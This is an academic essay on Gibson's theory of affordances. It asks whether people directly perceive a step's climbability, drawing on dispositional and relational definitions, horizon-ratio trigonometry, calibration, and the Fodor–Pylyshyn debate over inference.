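# Gibson's theory of affordances: whether we perceive climbability or represent things as climbable

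## What Gibson claimed about perceiving affordances

An affordance is what something in the environment offers a particular animal for action, for good or ill. A chair affords sitting to an adult, and the edge of a cliff affords falling. The American psychologist James J. Gibson (1904–1979) coined the noun from the verb *afford*. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his last book, *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he treated affordances as real features of the environment that exist whether or not anyone notices them. He also held that animals perceive them directly, without inference or internal representation. Few people dispute that a step can suit one person's legs and be too high for another's, but psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for more than forty years about whether we perceive affordances directly.

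Climbability, the affordance of being climbable by a given animal, is a good test case because the height of a step is easy to measure and a person either gets up it or does not. For stairs, "climbable" means climbable on two feet, without hands or knees.

### A person looks at a high step

When a person stops in front of a high step, looks at it, and goes up, what happens between light reaching the eye and the foot leaving the ground?

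Gibson claimed that when a person looks at a step they can climb, the light from the step and its surroundings already has a pattern that occurs only when a step is low enough for that person's legs. In his view, detecting this pattern is perceiving the step's climbability, and the person does it without calculating or recalling anything or forming an inner picture.

The standard view of the time was that perception depends on inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), who defended this view against Gibson, called it the Establishment theory. Inference draws consequences from premises and takes time, so on this view perception also involves memory. A person perceives the shape and size of a step and concludes, with some knowledge of their own legs, that it is climbable. This could involve two inferences, one from the light to the step's shape and size, and another from those to its climbability.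 Someone could accept the first inference as part of seeing and still say that climbability is only something the person comes to believe about the step.

In *Action-oriented Perception* (2010), the philosopher Nanay rejects that last move. Nanay thinks perceptual states represent objects as climbable much as they represent them as having a colour or a shape, and argues for this from what it takes to begin an action. Climbable always means climbable for someone, so the same tree can be climbable for a person and not for a dog. On this account, the step looks climbable to the person, though it may not be.

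We could not tell these accounts apart by watching someone climb a step, since the person climbs it on each account. But Nanay and Gibson disagree about more than the word "represent". On Nanay's reading, Gibson thought that we perceive affordances rather than objects, while Nanay assumes that we perceive objects and sometimes perceive them *as* climbable. Nanay also takes a Gibsonian affordance to concern what we should do with a thing, whereas climbability concerns what we can do with it. This second reading is doubtful, because Gibson's own examples include the brink of a cliff, which affords falling off even though we should not fall off it.

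### From surfaces to steps

Gibson started from the environment. In *The Meaningful Environment*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he described it in terms of surfaces and a medium (air, for land animals) rather than the planes and empty space of geometry. He reasoned that we would have to impose meanings on the entities of physics and mathematics if we perceived them, but that we can discover the meanings of surfaces, because surfaces already matter to an animal that has to stand on them.

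In Gibson's simplest case, a surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure each of these properties in standard units, but they make up an affordance of support only relative to an animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. If a supporting surface is also at the animal's knee height, it affords sitting, so a seat for an adult is too high for a toddler.

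Gibson wrote that easy slopes afford walking, while steep ones afford only climbing and cannot be flat, because the hands and feet need holds. People have altered the steep ground they live on by building stairways, whose steps afford stepping up or down "relative to the size of the person's legs". He therefore used the word *climbing* only for climbing with the hands and feet, whereas later experimenters who tested people with staircases used it for walking up them.

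Gibson suggested that the composition and layout of surfaces may constitute what they afford, in which case whoever perceives the layout perceives the affordance. But a step 70 centimetres high affords different things to a tall man and to a small child, so the perceiver must also perceive the layout relative to their own body. Gibson agreed, and thought that light carries information about the observer as well as the world. He wrote that "to perceive the world is to co-perceive oneself". For example, the observer's legs and hands are in view, and the light makes the height of a step available as a fraction of the observer's eye height.

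### What is in the light

The ambient optic array is the structured light that reaches a point of observation from every direction. Outdoors in daylight, light reflects from surface to surface until it fills the air. The light reaching any point is brighter from some directions than from others, because the surrounding surfaces lie at different angles and differ in texture and pigment. In an unpublished note, *The Psychology of Representation*, Gibson described the array as made up of components nested inside one another instead of separate rays. The largest division is between sky and ground, and the smaller ones range from hills and stairways down to the grain of the stone.

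Mace, in *Approaches to Cognition*, contrasts the array with the usual idea of a stimulus, which travels to an observer and sets off receptors. The array is simply there, and observers come to it, look around in it and leave. In an evenly lit fog, the receptors in the eye fire but there is nothing to see, which Gibson took as proof that vision needs structure in the light.

Some of that structure stays the same while other things change, and Gibson called such a pattern an invariant. For example, the sky remains paler and smoother than the ground at dusk and after a long walk. An earlier example of his is the texture gradient, the way the grain of a surface looks finer with distance. Very different textures can share the same gradient, and the observer sees the same slant in all of them.

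Invariants matter to Gibson because he thought some of them specify their sources. A pattern specifies a property of the environment when, by law, it occurs only if that property is present. Mace contrasts this with the lamp in a Boston church tower that signaled to Paul Revere that British troops were coming by land. The lamp informed Revere only because he had agreed on a code beforehand, and to anyone else it was a light high above the ground. Most theorists had treated the light at the eye like Revere's lamp, as ambiguous until the perceiver brings a store of possibilities to it. In another unpublished note, *"Information" in Visual Theory*, Gibson (1969) complained that people confused *information* in the sense of what the senses feed in with *information* in the sense of what is in the optic array. Observers need no code to use the information in the array, but they must be sensitive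 to it.

Mace defends Gibson's claim that light contains information specifying the environment by asking how anyone could reproduce the light of an open prairie, for a person free to walk around in it, without using a prairie. He notes that even film-makers with large budgets go on location. The argument is persuasive for a whole landscape explored on foot, but much weaker for a single step glanced at from a fixed spot, since a painted board might produce the same light.

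Gibson knew that it would be harder to persuade people that we perceive climbability than that we perceive slant. He imagined a sceptic who accepts that light can specify the layout of surfaces but doubts that it can specify what they are good for. He replied that a unique combination of invariants is itself an invariant, so a visual system that can detect the parts does not need to detect them separately and add them up. This reply helps only if a suitable combination exists, and Gibson admitted that experimenters could not think of a way to measure one. He told them that they did not have to quantify an invariant if they could describe it with mathematical precision, but the chapter contains no such description for a climbable step.

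### Pickup, and what comes first

Gibson called detecting an invariant, without inference or memory, *pickup*. He was much clearer about what pickup excludes than about what it is. Mace's summary of the theory mostly lists exclusions: no images or representations mediate perception, no memory or schema contributes to it, and it involves no computation. To describe what pickup is, Gibson compared it to resonance, as when one tuning fork sets another humming. In *Gibson and Gestalt*, Hatfield finds two levels in Gibson's account. Perceptual systems detect properties of the environment, and at a lower level a loop of moving sense organs, receptors and brain "resonates" to the information.

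Gibson himself was not satisfied with this. The *Introduction to the Purple Perils of James Gibson* describes the short, provocative notes, never meant for publication, that he circulated before his weekly seminar at Cornell University. In one of them, *The Problem of Information Pickup*, Gibson (1975) called the talk of systems that resonate and tune themselves vague, and asked what other metaphors psychology had. A discussion question for graduate students is limited evidence of his views, but the book that followed four years later did not replace the metaphor with a mechanism.

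The idea of information pickup let Gibson reverse the usual order of perception. Psychologists had assumed that we perceive objects by discriminating their qualities, such as colour, size and shape. Gibson proposed that when we look at objects, we perceive what they afford. We can report the qualities if an experimenter asks for them, but ordinarily we do not notice them one by one. He thought that infants, too, notice the meaning of a thing before they see its colour and form as such. His reason was partly what he called a guess, that a single invariant combination should be easier to perceive than all of its components. He also said that there was much evidence about infants, but cited none at that point.

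If Gibson was right, an animal can skip a lot of thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an ant and a drop of honey. An ant that perceives the drop as something to eat does not have to identify it as honey, remember that honey contains sugar, and work out that it can eat sugar. Likewise, a person facing a step can see that it is climbable without estimating its height, recalling the length of their own legs and comparing the two, or even knowing the word "step". For Gibson, a stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and a person can see what to do with it without classifying it.

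### Koffka's postbox

Gibson took the idea that things look meaningful from people with whom he disagreed. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), his doctoral dissertation refuted a thesis by a student of Kurt Koffka, a leading Gestalt psychologist, who held that we perceive organised wholes and not sums of sensations. Koffka later became Gibson's colleague at Smith College in Massachusetts. In *Principles of Gestalt Psychology* (1935), Koffka observed that the value of a thing seems as immediate as its colour. Fruit seems to ask to be eaten, and a postbox invites us to post a letter. He called this "demand character". Kurt Lewin had coined the German word *Aufforderungscharakter* for a similar idea. One translator rendered it as "invitation character" and another as "valence", which became the standard term. Lewin drew valences as arrows that push a person towards an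 object or away from it.

Koffka noticed that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post, although the metal box does not change when they post it. He concluded that the invitation belongs to the postbox as experienced. Kiverstein, van Dijk and Rietveld (2019), in *The field and landscape of affordances*, set out the underlying distinction between a "geographical" environment that everyone shares and a "behavioural" environment, the surroundings as a given animal perceives them. Koffka's example was a pair of chimpanzees with the same wooden box in the cage and bananas hanging out of reach. One chimpanzee uses the box to get the bananas, while the other sits on it, despondent.

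Gibson rejected this doubling of the postbox. He held that there is only one postbox, the real one, and that anyone who writes letters and lives where there is a postal service can mail them in it. A person's needs affect whether they attend to an affordance but don't change the affordance. An apple still affords eating to someone who has just had lunch, and a step is still climbable for someone who doesn't want to go upstairs. Psychologists can therefore measure an affordance relative to the body without considering the person's mood.

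However, if the wooden box affords standing on to both chimpanzees, Gibson can say that only one of them perceived this, but that doesn't explain why. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that psychology needs both the shared affordances and the few that invite a particular individual at a particular moment, because otherwise it cannot explain why the animal acts on one affordance and ignores the rest. They add that Koffka's behavioural environment was less private than Gibson claimed, since Koffka held that it depended on the geographical environment as well as on the organism.

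The postbox is also an awkward example for Gibson's own theory. He wrote that people apprehend its affordance whether it is in sight or out of sight, and that everyone over six knows where the nearest one is. But no light reaches a person from a postbox round the corner, so knowing where it stands looks a lot like memory. Nor is a postal system obviously visible in the surfaces of a metal box. The step is a much easier case, since its climbability depends only on its surfaces and the climber's legs.

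Designers often use *affordance* in a sense closer to Koffka's. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Donald Norman, who brought the word into design in 1988, treated affordances as a kind of mental representation.

### Inference, content and vehicle

When Gibson's followers say that perception involves no representation, they may be denying any of several things. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is what must be so for it to be right, and its vehicle is the physical state or process that carries the content. The same distinction applies outside the head. A newspaper forecast and a radio forecast can have the same content, that rain will fall by noon, but the vehicle is ink on paper in one and sound in the other.

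We can identify a representation's vehicle without knowing its content. Drayson notes in *What is action-oriented perception?*, a philosophical survey of the ways perception might be geared to action, that we can recognise a drawing as a map without knowing what it is a map of. If the person at the step has a representation, its content would be that this step is climbable, and its vehicle would be something like a pattern of neural activity.

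To deny inference is to say that the person does not work out from premises that something is climbable. Perception could still have representational content, and internal states could still carry it. When a car runs low on fuel, a float drops, a switch closes and a warning light comes on. Nothing in the car draws a conclusion, yet the light represents low fuel, and it is wrong when the switch sticks. A brain might contain a climbability detector that works in the same way. Evidence that people size up a step quickly and without deliberation would therefore count, at most, against inference.

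Denying that perception has content is more drastic, because it also rules out inference and representational vehicles. Inference needs premises, which have content, and a brain state that carries no content is not a vehicle. On this view, a person is in perceptual contact with a climbable step, but nothing in them is true or false of it. Drayson also describes a weaker sense of "content", in which the content of perception is just the way the world presents itself to the perceiver. Gibson could accept content in that sense, since he said himself that the brink of a cliff looks dangerous.

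Someone can deny that there are vehicles and still accept that the brain is active. They deny only that any brain state has the function of carrying the content "climbable". This is compatible with content in Drayson's weaker sense, because a person might see the step as climbable without any one neural state representing that fact.

Gibson did not divide his claims this way. In the chapter on affordances he argued at length against the idea that perceivers add meaning to bare sensations, and he did not raise the question of vehicles. His sympathisers need not accept all the denials. Hatfield argues that they can allow that rule-governed psychological processes produce the way things appear to us, without treating perception as an intellectual exercise or supposing that we see private mental objects instead of the world.

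Drayson links content to vehicles through the reasons for positing vehicles. If we perceive a mountain's climbability without perceptually representing the mountain as climbable, it is unclear why anyone would posit vehicles of representation at all, and Drayson takes this to be the essence of Gibson's view. The argument removes only one reason for believing in vehicles. There may be others, such as the need to explain how people can think about a mountain once it is out of sight.

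## What climbability is and how light could carry information about it

Gibson wrote that an affordance refers to both the environment and the animal, but he left open what it is a property of. Climbability might be a property of the step, a property of the step and the climber together, or a relation between them. His followers have argued about this for decades. The answer determines what light has to carry information about if people see climbability directly.

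### Step, climber or both

In 1992 the psychologist Michael Turvey proposed the definition of affordances that most later writers either adopt or criticize. He wanted to explain how animals plan. An animal needs to perceive that it can climb something before climbing it, but a mere possibility seems a strange thing to perceive. Turvey answered that affordances are dispositions, like the solubility of salt, which is a real property of the salt even when it isn't dissolving.

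The blog post *Affordances, Part 1* (2010) explains that Turvey's comparison with salt also depends on solubility having a partner, water's power to dissolve things. When salt and water meet, the salt dissolves. In the same way, a step's climbability is a disposition of the step, and its partner is a disposition of the animal, which Turvey called an *effectivity*. The animal climbs the step when the two dispositions meet.

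His formal definition uses a person climbing stairs as its example. Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, quote it in the course of looking for a definition that would help them to control robots. Suppose the stairs have a property *p* and the person has a property *q*. Then *p* is an affordance of the stairs, and *q* is the matching effectivity of the person, if and only if there is a third property *r* such that:

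- the stairs and the person, joined together, have *r*;
- joined together, they have neither *p* nor *q*;
- neither the stairs nor the person has *r* alone.

Here *r* is the climbing. The middle condition is odd. It works for salt, because dissolved salt has lost the attraction between ions that made it soluble, but a staircase is still climbable when somebody is halfway up, and the climber's legs are the same as at the bottom. *Affordances, Part 1* sides with Turvey on the main point but admits to not understanding this condition.

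The psychologist Thomas Stoffregen disagreed with Turvey about what climbability is a property of. In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), he argued that affordances are emergent properties of the animal and its environment taken together. According to Şahin and colleagues, one of his reasons was that if affordances belong only to the environment, an animal that perceives them learns nothing about itself. It would then have to infer what is available to *it*, and Gibson wanted to avoid this kind of inference. Stoffregen's definition keeps the stairs, the person and their properties *p* and *q*, but identifies the affordance with a higher-order property that arises from the relation between *p* and *q* and belongs only to the pair.

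In the same year, the philosopher Anthony Chemero defined affordances as relations between the abilities of animals and features of their surroundings. He wrote them in the form Affords-φ (feature, ability), where φ is the behaviour. For a step, φ would be climbing, the feature might be the height of the riser (the vertical face), and the ability would be whatever lets the person step up. Chemero meant something broader by "ability" than a body measurement such as leg length.

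### An empty library and a broken leg

Gibson has to say that the stairs in a locked, empty library are climbable. Turvey can easily agree, because the stairs are climbable in the way that salt in a jar is soluble. Chemero can agree too, as long as there are climbers somewhere, because a relation can hold at a distance. A woman asleep at home is still older than her brother in another country, and she still has the ability that matches the library's stairs. But if every animal with legs died out, the stairs would no longer afford climbing on Chemero's definition, even though the stairs themselves had not changed. Turvey may not avoid this result either, since he thought that dispositions come in pairs.

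The library is the hardest case for Stoffregen, whose example of a system is a person climbing stairs. If the system exists only during the climb, the stairs are not climbable until someone is climbing them, so their climbability cannot help anyone decide whether to climb. If the system also includes the sleeping woman and the locked library, the stairs are climbable, but the word "system" adds little and the view is hard to distinguish from Chemero's.

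Now suppose the woman breaks her leg. The stairs and the length of her leg are the same as before, but she can't climb the stairs on two feet. Chemero's account is the simplest, because it says she has lost the ability and so the relation no longer holds. Stoffregen can say that the pair has changed. Turvey has to say that the stairs have lost an affordance, at least for her, although they have not changed. That seems like a bad result for anyone who thinks climbability is a property of the stairs.

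It is quite ordinary for some of an object's powers to depend on something outside it. In *Perceiving Potentiality*, Vetter borrows the philosopher McKitrick's example of a key that has the power to open a particular door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses this power, though nobody has touched the key. Vetter distinguishes this power from one the key has in itself, the power to open locks of a certain shape, which it would have even if no such lock existed. On Vetter's account, the key and the door together have the power for one to open the other, and this gives the key its further power to open this door.

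The same division applies to the stairs. They are strong enough and low enough for any animal with suitable legs to climb, and that remains true when the library is empty, after the fracture, and even if no animals with legs are left. The woman and the stairs together had a power that the fracture destroyed, and being climbable for her was a property the stairs had because of that joint power. Turvey, Stoffregen and Chemero can therefore all be describing something real, and much of their disagreement is about which of these things to call the affordance. Other writers link affordances to natural selection and make them relative to whole populations. On their view, the stairs stay climbable for humans even when one person breaks a leg. That may be useful to a biologist, but it is of little use to the woman on crutches.

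Turvey's definition also seems to make climbing compulsory. He wrote that dispositions "never fail to be actualized" when they meet suitable circumstances. This is true of salt dissolving, but a healthy person can stand in front of a low step without climbing it. Stoffregen objected that affordances concern what an animal can do, not what it must do. In 2003 the philosopher Scarantino offered a weaker dispositional account, on which a step affords climbing to someone if, under the right conditions, there is some positive probability that they would climb it.

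One could count the person's trying among the right conditions, so that a climbable step is one that the person would climb if they tried. This deals well with the broken leg, since the woman would try and fail. Vetter thinks this is still too strict, because an object can afford grasping to an infant who fails in most attempts to grasp it. She holds instead that an affordance involves only a possibility, which can be easier or harder to realise. Scarantino's talk of probability seems to cover the clumsy infant as well, so I would give this objection little weight. Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani (2024) doubt that we must choose a single dispositional account, and argue that different accounts capture different aspects of how affordances show up in visual and motor processing, in healthy people and in patients.

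None of these definitions settles whether we see climbability or infer it. A disposition of the step could be visible, or a person could work it out from the step's shape. But the definitions all make climbability depend on the animal as well as the step, so light that carried information only about the step's height in centimetres would not be enough for a person to see whether they could climb it.

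### The height of a step in eye heights

A good candidate for the mathematical description that is missing from Gibson's chapter needs only school trigonometry.

A person stands on level ground and looks at a single vertical step. Let *E* be the height of the person's eye, *h* the height of the step and *d* the distance to it. On level ground the horizon is at eye level, so the line from the eye to the horizon is horizontal. Let *a* be the angle from that line down to the top edge of the step, and *b* the larger angle down to its base. The base is *E* below the eye and *d* away, and the top is *E* − *h* below the eye and also *d* away. Therefore:

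tan *b* = *E* / *d*

tan *a* = (*E* − *h*) / *d*

When we divide the second line by the first, the distance cancels:

tan *a* / tan *b* = (*E* − *h*) / *E* = 1 − *h*/*E*

and so

*h*/*E* = 1 − tan *a* / tan *b*.

The left-hand side is the step's height as a fraction of the observer's eye height, and the right-hand side contains only angles that are in the optic array. An observer who is sensitive to this relation between the angles doesn't need to know the distance or measure anything in metres. Psychologists call the relation the horizon ratio, and *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) gives it in a form that also covers objects taller than the observer. By this relation, any object whose top just reaches the horizon is exactly as tall as the observer's eye is high, however far away it stands.

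Take an eye height of 1.6 m and a step 0.8 m high. From 3.2 m away, the tangent of the angle to the base is 1.6/3.2 = 0.5, and the tangent of the angle to the top is 0.8/3.2 = 0.25. The step is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 of an eye height. Both angles grow as the person walks towards the step, but the result stays the same:

| Distance | tan *b* (base) | tan *a* (top) | *h*/*E* |
|---|---|---|---|
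| 6.4 m | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3.2 m | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 m | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ratio of the two tangents is therefore an invariant in Gibson's sense.

Whether a step is climbable depends on how high the person can step. Suppose their legs are 0.8 m long and they can step up to 0.88 of their leg length, the figure Warren obtained in experiments on stairs in 1984. The limit is then 0.704 m, or 0.44 of their eye height, so the step in the example, at 0.5 of their eye height, is too high. In terms of the light alone, a step is climbable for this person whenever tan *a* divided by tan *b* is at least 0.56. A visual system that responded to this ratio could sort steps into climbable and unclimbable without first estimating their distance or height.

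A similar formula gives the width of a gap between two walls: the width divided by eye height is twice the tangent of half the gap's visual angle, divided by tan *b*. Warren and Suzanne Whang asked large and small adults to walk through gaps of different widths and recorded when they turned their shoulders. Large people started turning at wider gaps than small people, but both groups started at about 1.3 times their shoulder width. Other participants judged whether they could walk through without turning, and said yes down to about 1.16 times their shoulder width, whatever their size.

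Participants in the judging experiment made similar judgements whether they looked with one eye from a fixed spot 5 m away or walked towards the gap with both eyes open. The formula requires neither a second eye nor movement. Shoulder width is about a quarter of standing eye height, so 1.16 shoulder widths is 0.29 of eye height. When the experimenters secretly raised the floor beyond a viewing screen, the judgements shifted about as far as that number predicts. So people's judgements follow a ratio of this kind, but the experiment doesn't show whether they respond to the ratio directly or use it as a premise.

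### Long grass and a hanging box

The formula gives the right answer only if the ground is level from the person's feet to the step and the base of the step is in view. Small departures from these conditions can matter. Suppose grass hides the bottom 20 cm of the 0.8 m step, and the person mistakes the top of the grass for the base. From 3.2 m away, the tangent to the apparent base is 1.4/3.2 = 0.4375, and the formula gives 1 − 0.25/0.4375, or about 0.43. This is under the limit of 0.44, so a step nearly 10 cm too high would be classed as climbable.

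Rising ground causes the opposite mistake. If the step stands on ground 20 cm higher than the ground under the person's feet, the formula divides the step's height by the eye's height above the step's base, which is only 1.4 m. A climbable step of 0.65 m then comes out at 0.46 of an eye height and looks too high to climb. The error disappears when the person walks up to the step and stands on the same ground. This fits Gibson's view of perception as something people do while moving about.

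The person also needs a horizon, which is usually hidden indoors, where most stairs are. Movement helps here too. When someone walks forward, everything in view streams outwards from the point they are heading for, called the focus of expansion. On level ground the eye moves horizontally, so this point lies at eye height on whatever surface is ahead, and Warren notes that it can therefore serve as a horizon.

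More importantly, without the level-ground condition, the two angles at a single eye at a fixed point cannot distinguish a tall step on the ground from a box half its height in mid-air. Suppose a box 0.4 m tall hangs 1.6 m from the observer, with its lower edge 0.8 m above the ground. The tangent of the angle down to its lower edge is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, and the tangent of the angle down to its top is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. The 0.8 m step standing 3.2 m away gives the same two angles.

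Textbooks on vision usually begin with this kind of case. Any image could have come from infinitely many scenes, so recovering the scene from the image is an *ill-posed* problem, meaning one with no unique solution. The usual conclusion is that the perceiver must use prior knowledge to infer the most likely scene.

### Warren's case that perception is well posed

Warren thinks this is the wrong place to start. If vision needs prior knowledge of the world, we have to explain how animals acquired that knowledge without already being able to see. He points instead to the environment, where gravity normally keeps objects and land animals on the ground. When it does, the angles fit only one height, measured in eye heights. So the problem may be well posed in an animal's natural environment, though it is ill-posed as a matter of logic.

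Warren sums up Gibson's legacy in what he calls the Information Hypothesis, which is that for every property of the environment that animals can perceive, some pattern, however complicated, specifies it. In a footnote, he says that the wording is his own, adapted from an earlier hypothesis of Gibson's by adding the word "perceivable". The addition makes the hypothesis much more modest. It implies only that when an animal perceives something successfully there is a pattern to be found, not that every property of the world has one.

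This modesty makes Warren's hypothesis hard to refute. If researchers fail to find the pattern for some property, he can always say that they haven't been clever enough yet. It is therefore better to judge the hypothesis by whether it leads people to patterns that they would otherwise have missed.

His best example is an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which surrounds itself with a weak electric field and senses objects up to 12 cm away by the "shadow" they cast on its skin, a local change in voltage. The shadow is wider if the object is bigger, but also if it is further away, so its width is as ambiguous as the angles of a hanging box. The biologist von der Emde and his colleagues found that the steepest slope of the shadow divided by its peak strength varies with distance but hardly at all with the size, shape or material of most objects. When they trained fish to swim to the nearer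 of two objects, this ratio closely predicted the fish's choices.

One exception was a perfect metal sphere, which at 3 cm away gives the same ratio as a cube 4.5 cm away. The fish misjudged the distance of spheres by the predicted 1.5 cm. This doesn't trouble Warren, because perfect metal spheres are rare in the fish's habitat. I think it should trouble him a little, because specification was supposed to be a matter of law, and the laws of physics allow metal spheres in rivers and boxes on strings. The usual conditions in a particular place rule them out, and Warren accepts this when he defines information relative to an animal's niche.

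Defenders of inference will say that this is just prior knowledge under another name, since a fish that misjudges a sphere seems to be assuming that it has met an ordinary object. Warren anticipated this objection. He distinguishes the regularities of a niche, which are facts about the niche, from priors, which are *beliefs* about such facts inside the perceiver, according to the theory that perception is statistical inference. He grants that a statistician could describe the regularities as priors, and that a pattern which specifies a property would then make the property almost certain, but he denies that the visual system contains this description. A fish can swim without knowing hydrodynamics, because its body and movements suit the water. He adds that defenders of inference, when pressed, tend to say that the "knowledge" may be no more than filters or connection strengths in a neural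 network, and he thinks the word is then a metaphor.

He is right that something can depend on a regularity without representing it. A pendulum clock keeps good time only in the Earth's gravity, and nobody thinks it has beliefs about gravity. The visual system could be like the clock, but to show that it is, one would have to test how it behaves when the regularity fails, and whether people who know that a box is hanging on a string can take this into account when they judge whether it is climbable.

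Warren also offers an old student project as evidence that patterns of this kind matter. Michael Kalish trained a simple neural network to catch a ball, and varied how closely the network's visual input correlated with where the ball would arrive. The network needed fewer rounds of training once the correlation passed 0.90, and far fewer once it passed 0.95. This is weak support for Gibson's side, because people who think perception involves inference would also expect a nearly perfect cue to be easier to learn from.

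### From eye height to leg length

Gravity and level ground are much the same for everyone, but leg length varies, even among people with the same eye height. Suppose two people both have an eye height of 1.6 m, but one has legs 0.8 m long and the other has legs 0.72 m long. They take turns looking at a 0.68 m step from the same spot. The step is 0.425 of an eye height for both of them, and the light reaching the eye is the same. The highest step each person can climb is 0.88 of their leg length. For the person with longer legs, this is 0.704 m, or 0.44 of an eye height, so the step is climbable. For the other person, it is 0.634 m, or just under 0.40 of an eye height, so the step is too high.

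The light from the step therefore gives its height relative to eye height, and something else has to connect eye height to leg length. Looking down at your feet doesn't obviously help, because that gives eye height again, and the hip joint, where the leg begins, is hidden under clothes and flesh.

The woman's broken leg changes whether she can climb the library stairs, but it changes neither the light from the stairs nor the ratio of her leg length to her eye height. This is awkward for *Higher order affordances* (2025), which contains the boldest recent version of the Gibsonian claim, that all affordances lawfully structure the energy around an animal and the animal can therefore perceive any of them directly. If so, the fracture would have to change some other kind of energy, perhaps the forces on her leg when she tries to stand. Warren says more cautiously that animals can perceive an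 affordance if there is information that specifies the relation between animal and environment, and he leaves it to experiments to find out which affordances meet that condition.

His account of the missing link is *calibration*, the adjustment, through experience, of how a pattern in the light guides a judgement or an action. By going up and down steps, a person comes to respond differently to ratios below 0.44 than to ratios above it, without needing to know the length of their legs or the height of their eyes. If the body changes, the response has to change with it. In Warren's example, someone who puts on a backpack has to readjust to which gaps they can pass through. Each time locusts moult into a larger body, they have to readjust to the width of gap they can step across, which they do by walking over gaps.

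A flying bumblebee has no standing eye height, so the horizon ratio gives it no information about size. Yet bumblebees turn sideways to get through gaps narrower than about two wingspans, and small bees start turning at narrower gaps than large ones. Before going through, a bee hovers in front of the gap and swings from side to side. As the gap narrows from two wingspans to less than one, the number of swings rises from about two to ten.

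Warren and his colleagues worked out how these swings could supply a scale. A hovering bee moves sideways by rolling its body, and for small angles its sideways acceleration is the roll angle times the acceleration due to gravity. The bee keeps its head upright, so it can sense the roll through its neck. Its speed at any moment in the swing is its acceleration times the time since the swing began. This speed, along with the direction of an edge of the gap and how fast that direction is changing, gives the distance to that edge. The distances and directions of the two edges give the width of the gap.

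That is still a width, not a number of wingspans. Bees' wings start to hit the sides when gaps are narrower than about 1.5 wingspans, and Warren suggests that bees probably calibrate the width through these collisions, though he doesn't claim that anyone has shown this.

Critics say that calibration is stored knowledge of the body. They argue that the value 0.44 is a representation because the person must retain it between staircases, it concerns what that person's legs can do, and it can be wrong, as it would be for a teenager after a growth spurt or for the woman on her first day in plaster. Gibsonians can answer that a kitchen scale also keeps its setting overnight and can go out of adjustment, yet nobody thinks the scale knows anything about what it weighs. But the scale is wrong only by the standards of the cook who uses it, whereas a teenager who trips on the stairs has made their own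 mistake.

If people store the length of their legs as a fact, they should be able to use it for stepping up, sitting down and straddling a fence, and learning that it has changed should improve all of these at once. If they have only adjusted one response to one pattern, practice at stepping should improve little besides stepping. Warren cites evidence that people learn which gaps they can squeeze through from experience of squeezing in particular, which fits the second possibility better. The evidence doesn't rule out representation, though, because a brain could store a separate fact for each thing the body can do.

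## The dispute over whether perception can do without inference

The dispute over whether a calibrated response counts as knowledge is a recent form of an older one over whether Gibson's theory can do without inference. In 1981 the journal *Cognition* published two long papers on the older question. In *How direct is visual perception?*, the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn argued that the theory needs inference, and that filling in its gaps turns it into the theory Gibson wanted to replace. Michael Turvey, who defined affordances as dispositions, wrote an even longer reply with three other followers of Gibson, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace.

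The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the papers suggests. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that people detect some things without inference, because an inference needs premises and these can't all be conclusions of earlier inferences. Turvey and his colleagues accepted that people sometimes infer. They disagreed about how much an animal can detect without inference, including whether it can detect that a step is climbable.

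### Shoes and Leonardos

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that Gibson's theory is trivially true unless it limits what can count as an invariant and what can count as pickup. Without such limits, one could say that people recognize shoes by picking up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes and only shoes have. One could also say that the art historian Bernard Berenson, who could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking at it, picked up the property of being by Leonardo. No observation could count against such explanations, and they explain nothing. "We see that a step is climbable by picking up its climbability" would be equally empty.

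Gibson would not have accepted the shoe explanation either, so his critics searched his last book for a rule that excludes it. Limiting what animals pick up to "ecological" properties, such as being an obstacle or a shelter, doesn't exclude it, because Gibson's only test of whether a property is ecological seemed to be that animals like us can perceive it, and people can perceive that something is a shoe. Another possible rule is that we pick up whatever strikes us first when we look. Affordances fit this rule well, but texture gradients fit it badly, since it took careful experiments to discover that vision uses them. The critics also cited Hess's finding that how attractive a face looks depends partly on the size of its pupils, which people may not notice. What strikes us is therefore a poor guide to what the visual system uses.

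Gibson also suggested that we pick up whatever our perceptual systems respond to. He described the visual system as two eyes in a head that can turn, on a body that can walk, and didn't include the brain. If we include the brain, the system responds to everything people can see, including shoes and paintings by Leonardo.

The remaining rule was that animals pick up only those properties that laws of nature connect with the light. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that this rule had real content and that affordances would fail it. Turvey and his colleagues adopted it. On their definition, an animal perceives a property only if a law connects the property with a pattern in the light (or in some other form of energy) that is unique to that property in the animal's niche. The property must be present, the pattern must reach the animal, and the animal must detect it. Their examples of affordances include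 things to grab, dig into, climb up and land on. They point out that a shoe is an object with several affordances, not an affordance itself. In their strict sense of perceiving, someone who sees that a thing is a shoe is making a judgment rather than perceiving.

This answers the charge that the theory is empty, because some things people do with their eyes no longer count as perceiving. But it also means that much of what people ordinarily call seeing is not perceiving, including seeing Gibson's postbox as a place to post a letter.

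### Is there a law about climbable steps?

Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true. When they wrote, every mammal anyone had observed had a heart and had been born before 1982. These observations are a good reason to expect the next mammal to have a heart, but no reason to expect births to stop in 1982. Similarly, there are laws about gold but none about somebody's grandmother's favourite metal, even if that metal is gold, because the laws would still apply to gold if she changed her mind.

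Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that things can share an affordance without sharing a pattern in the light. Bread, oysters and honey, for example, are all edible but have no such pattern in common. At most, things that share an affordance often share a shape or a colour, and there are laws connecting shapes and colours with light. A person would then have to infer from the shape and colour that the thing is food, and Gibson denied that perceiving an affordance requires inference.

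Climbability is a much better case for Gibson than edibility. The chemistry that makes a mushroom safe to eat isn't visible on its surface. Whether a person can climb a step usually depends on its height, and on level ground the ratio of two angles at the eye gives that height as a fraction of eye height.

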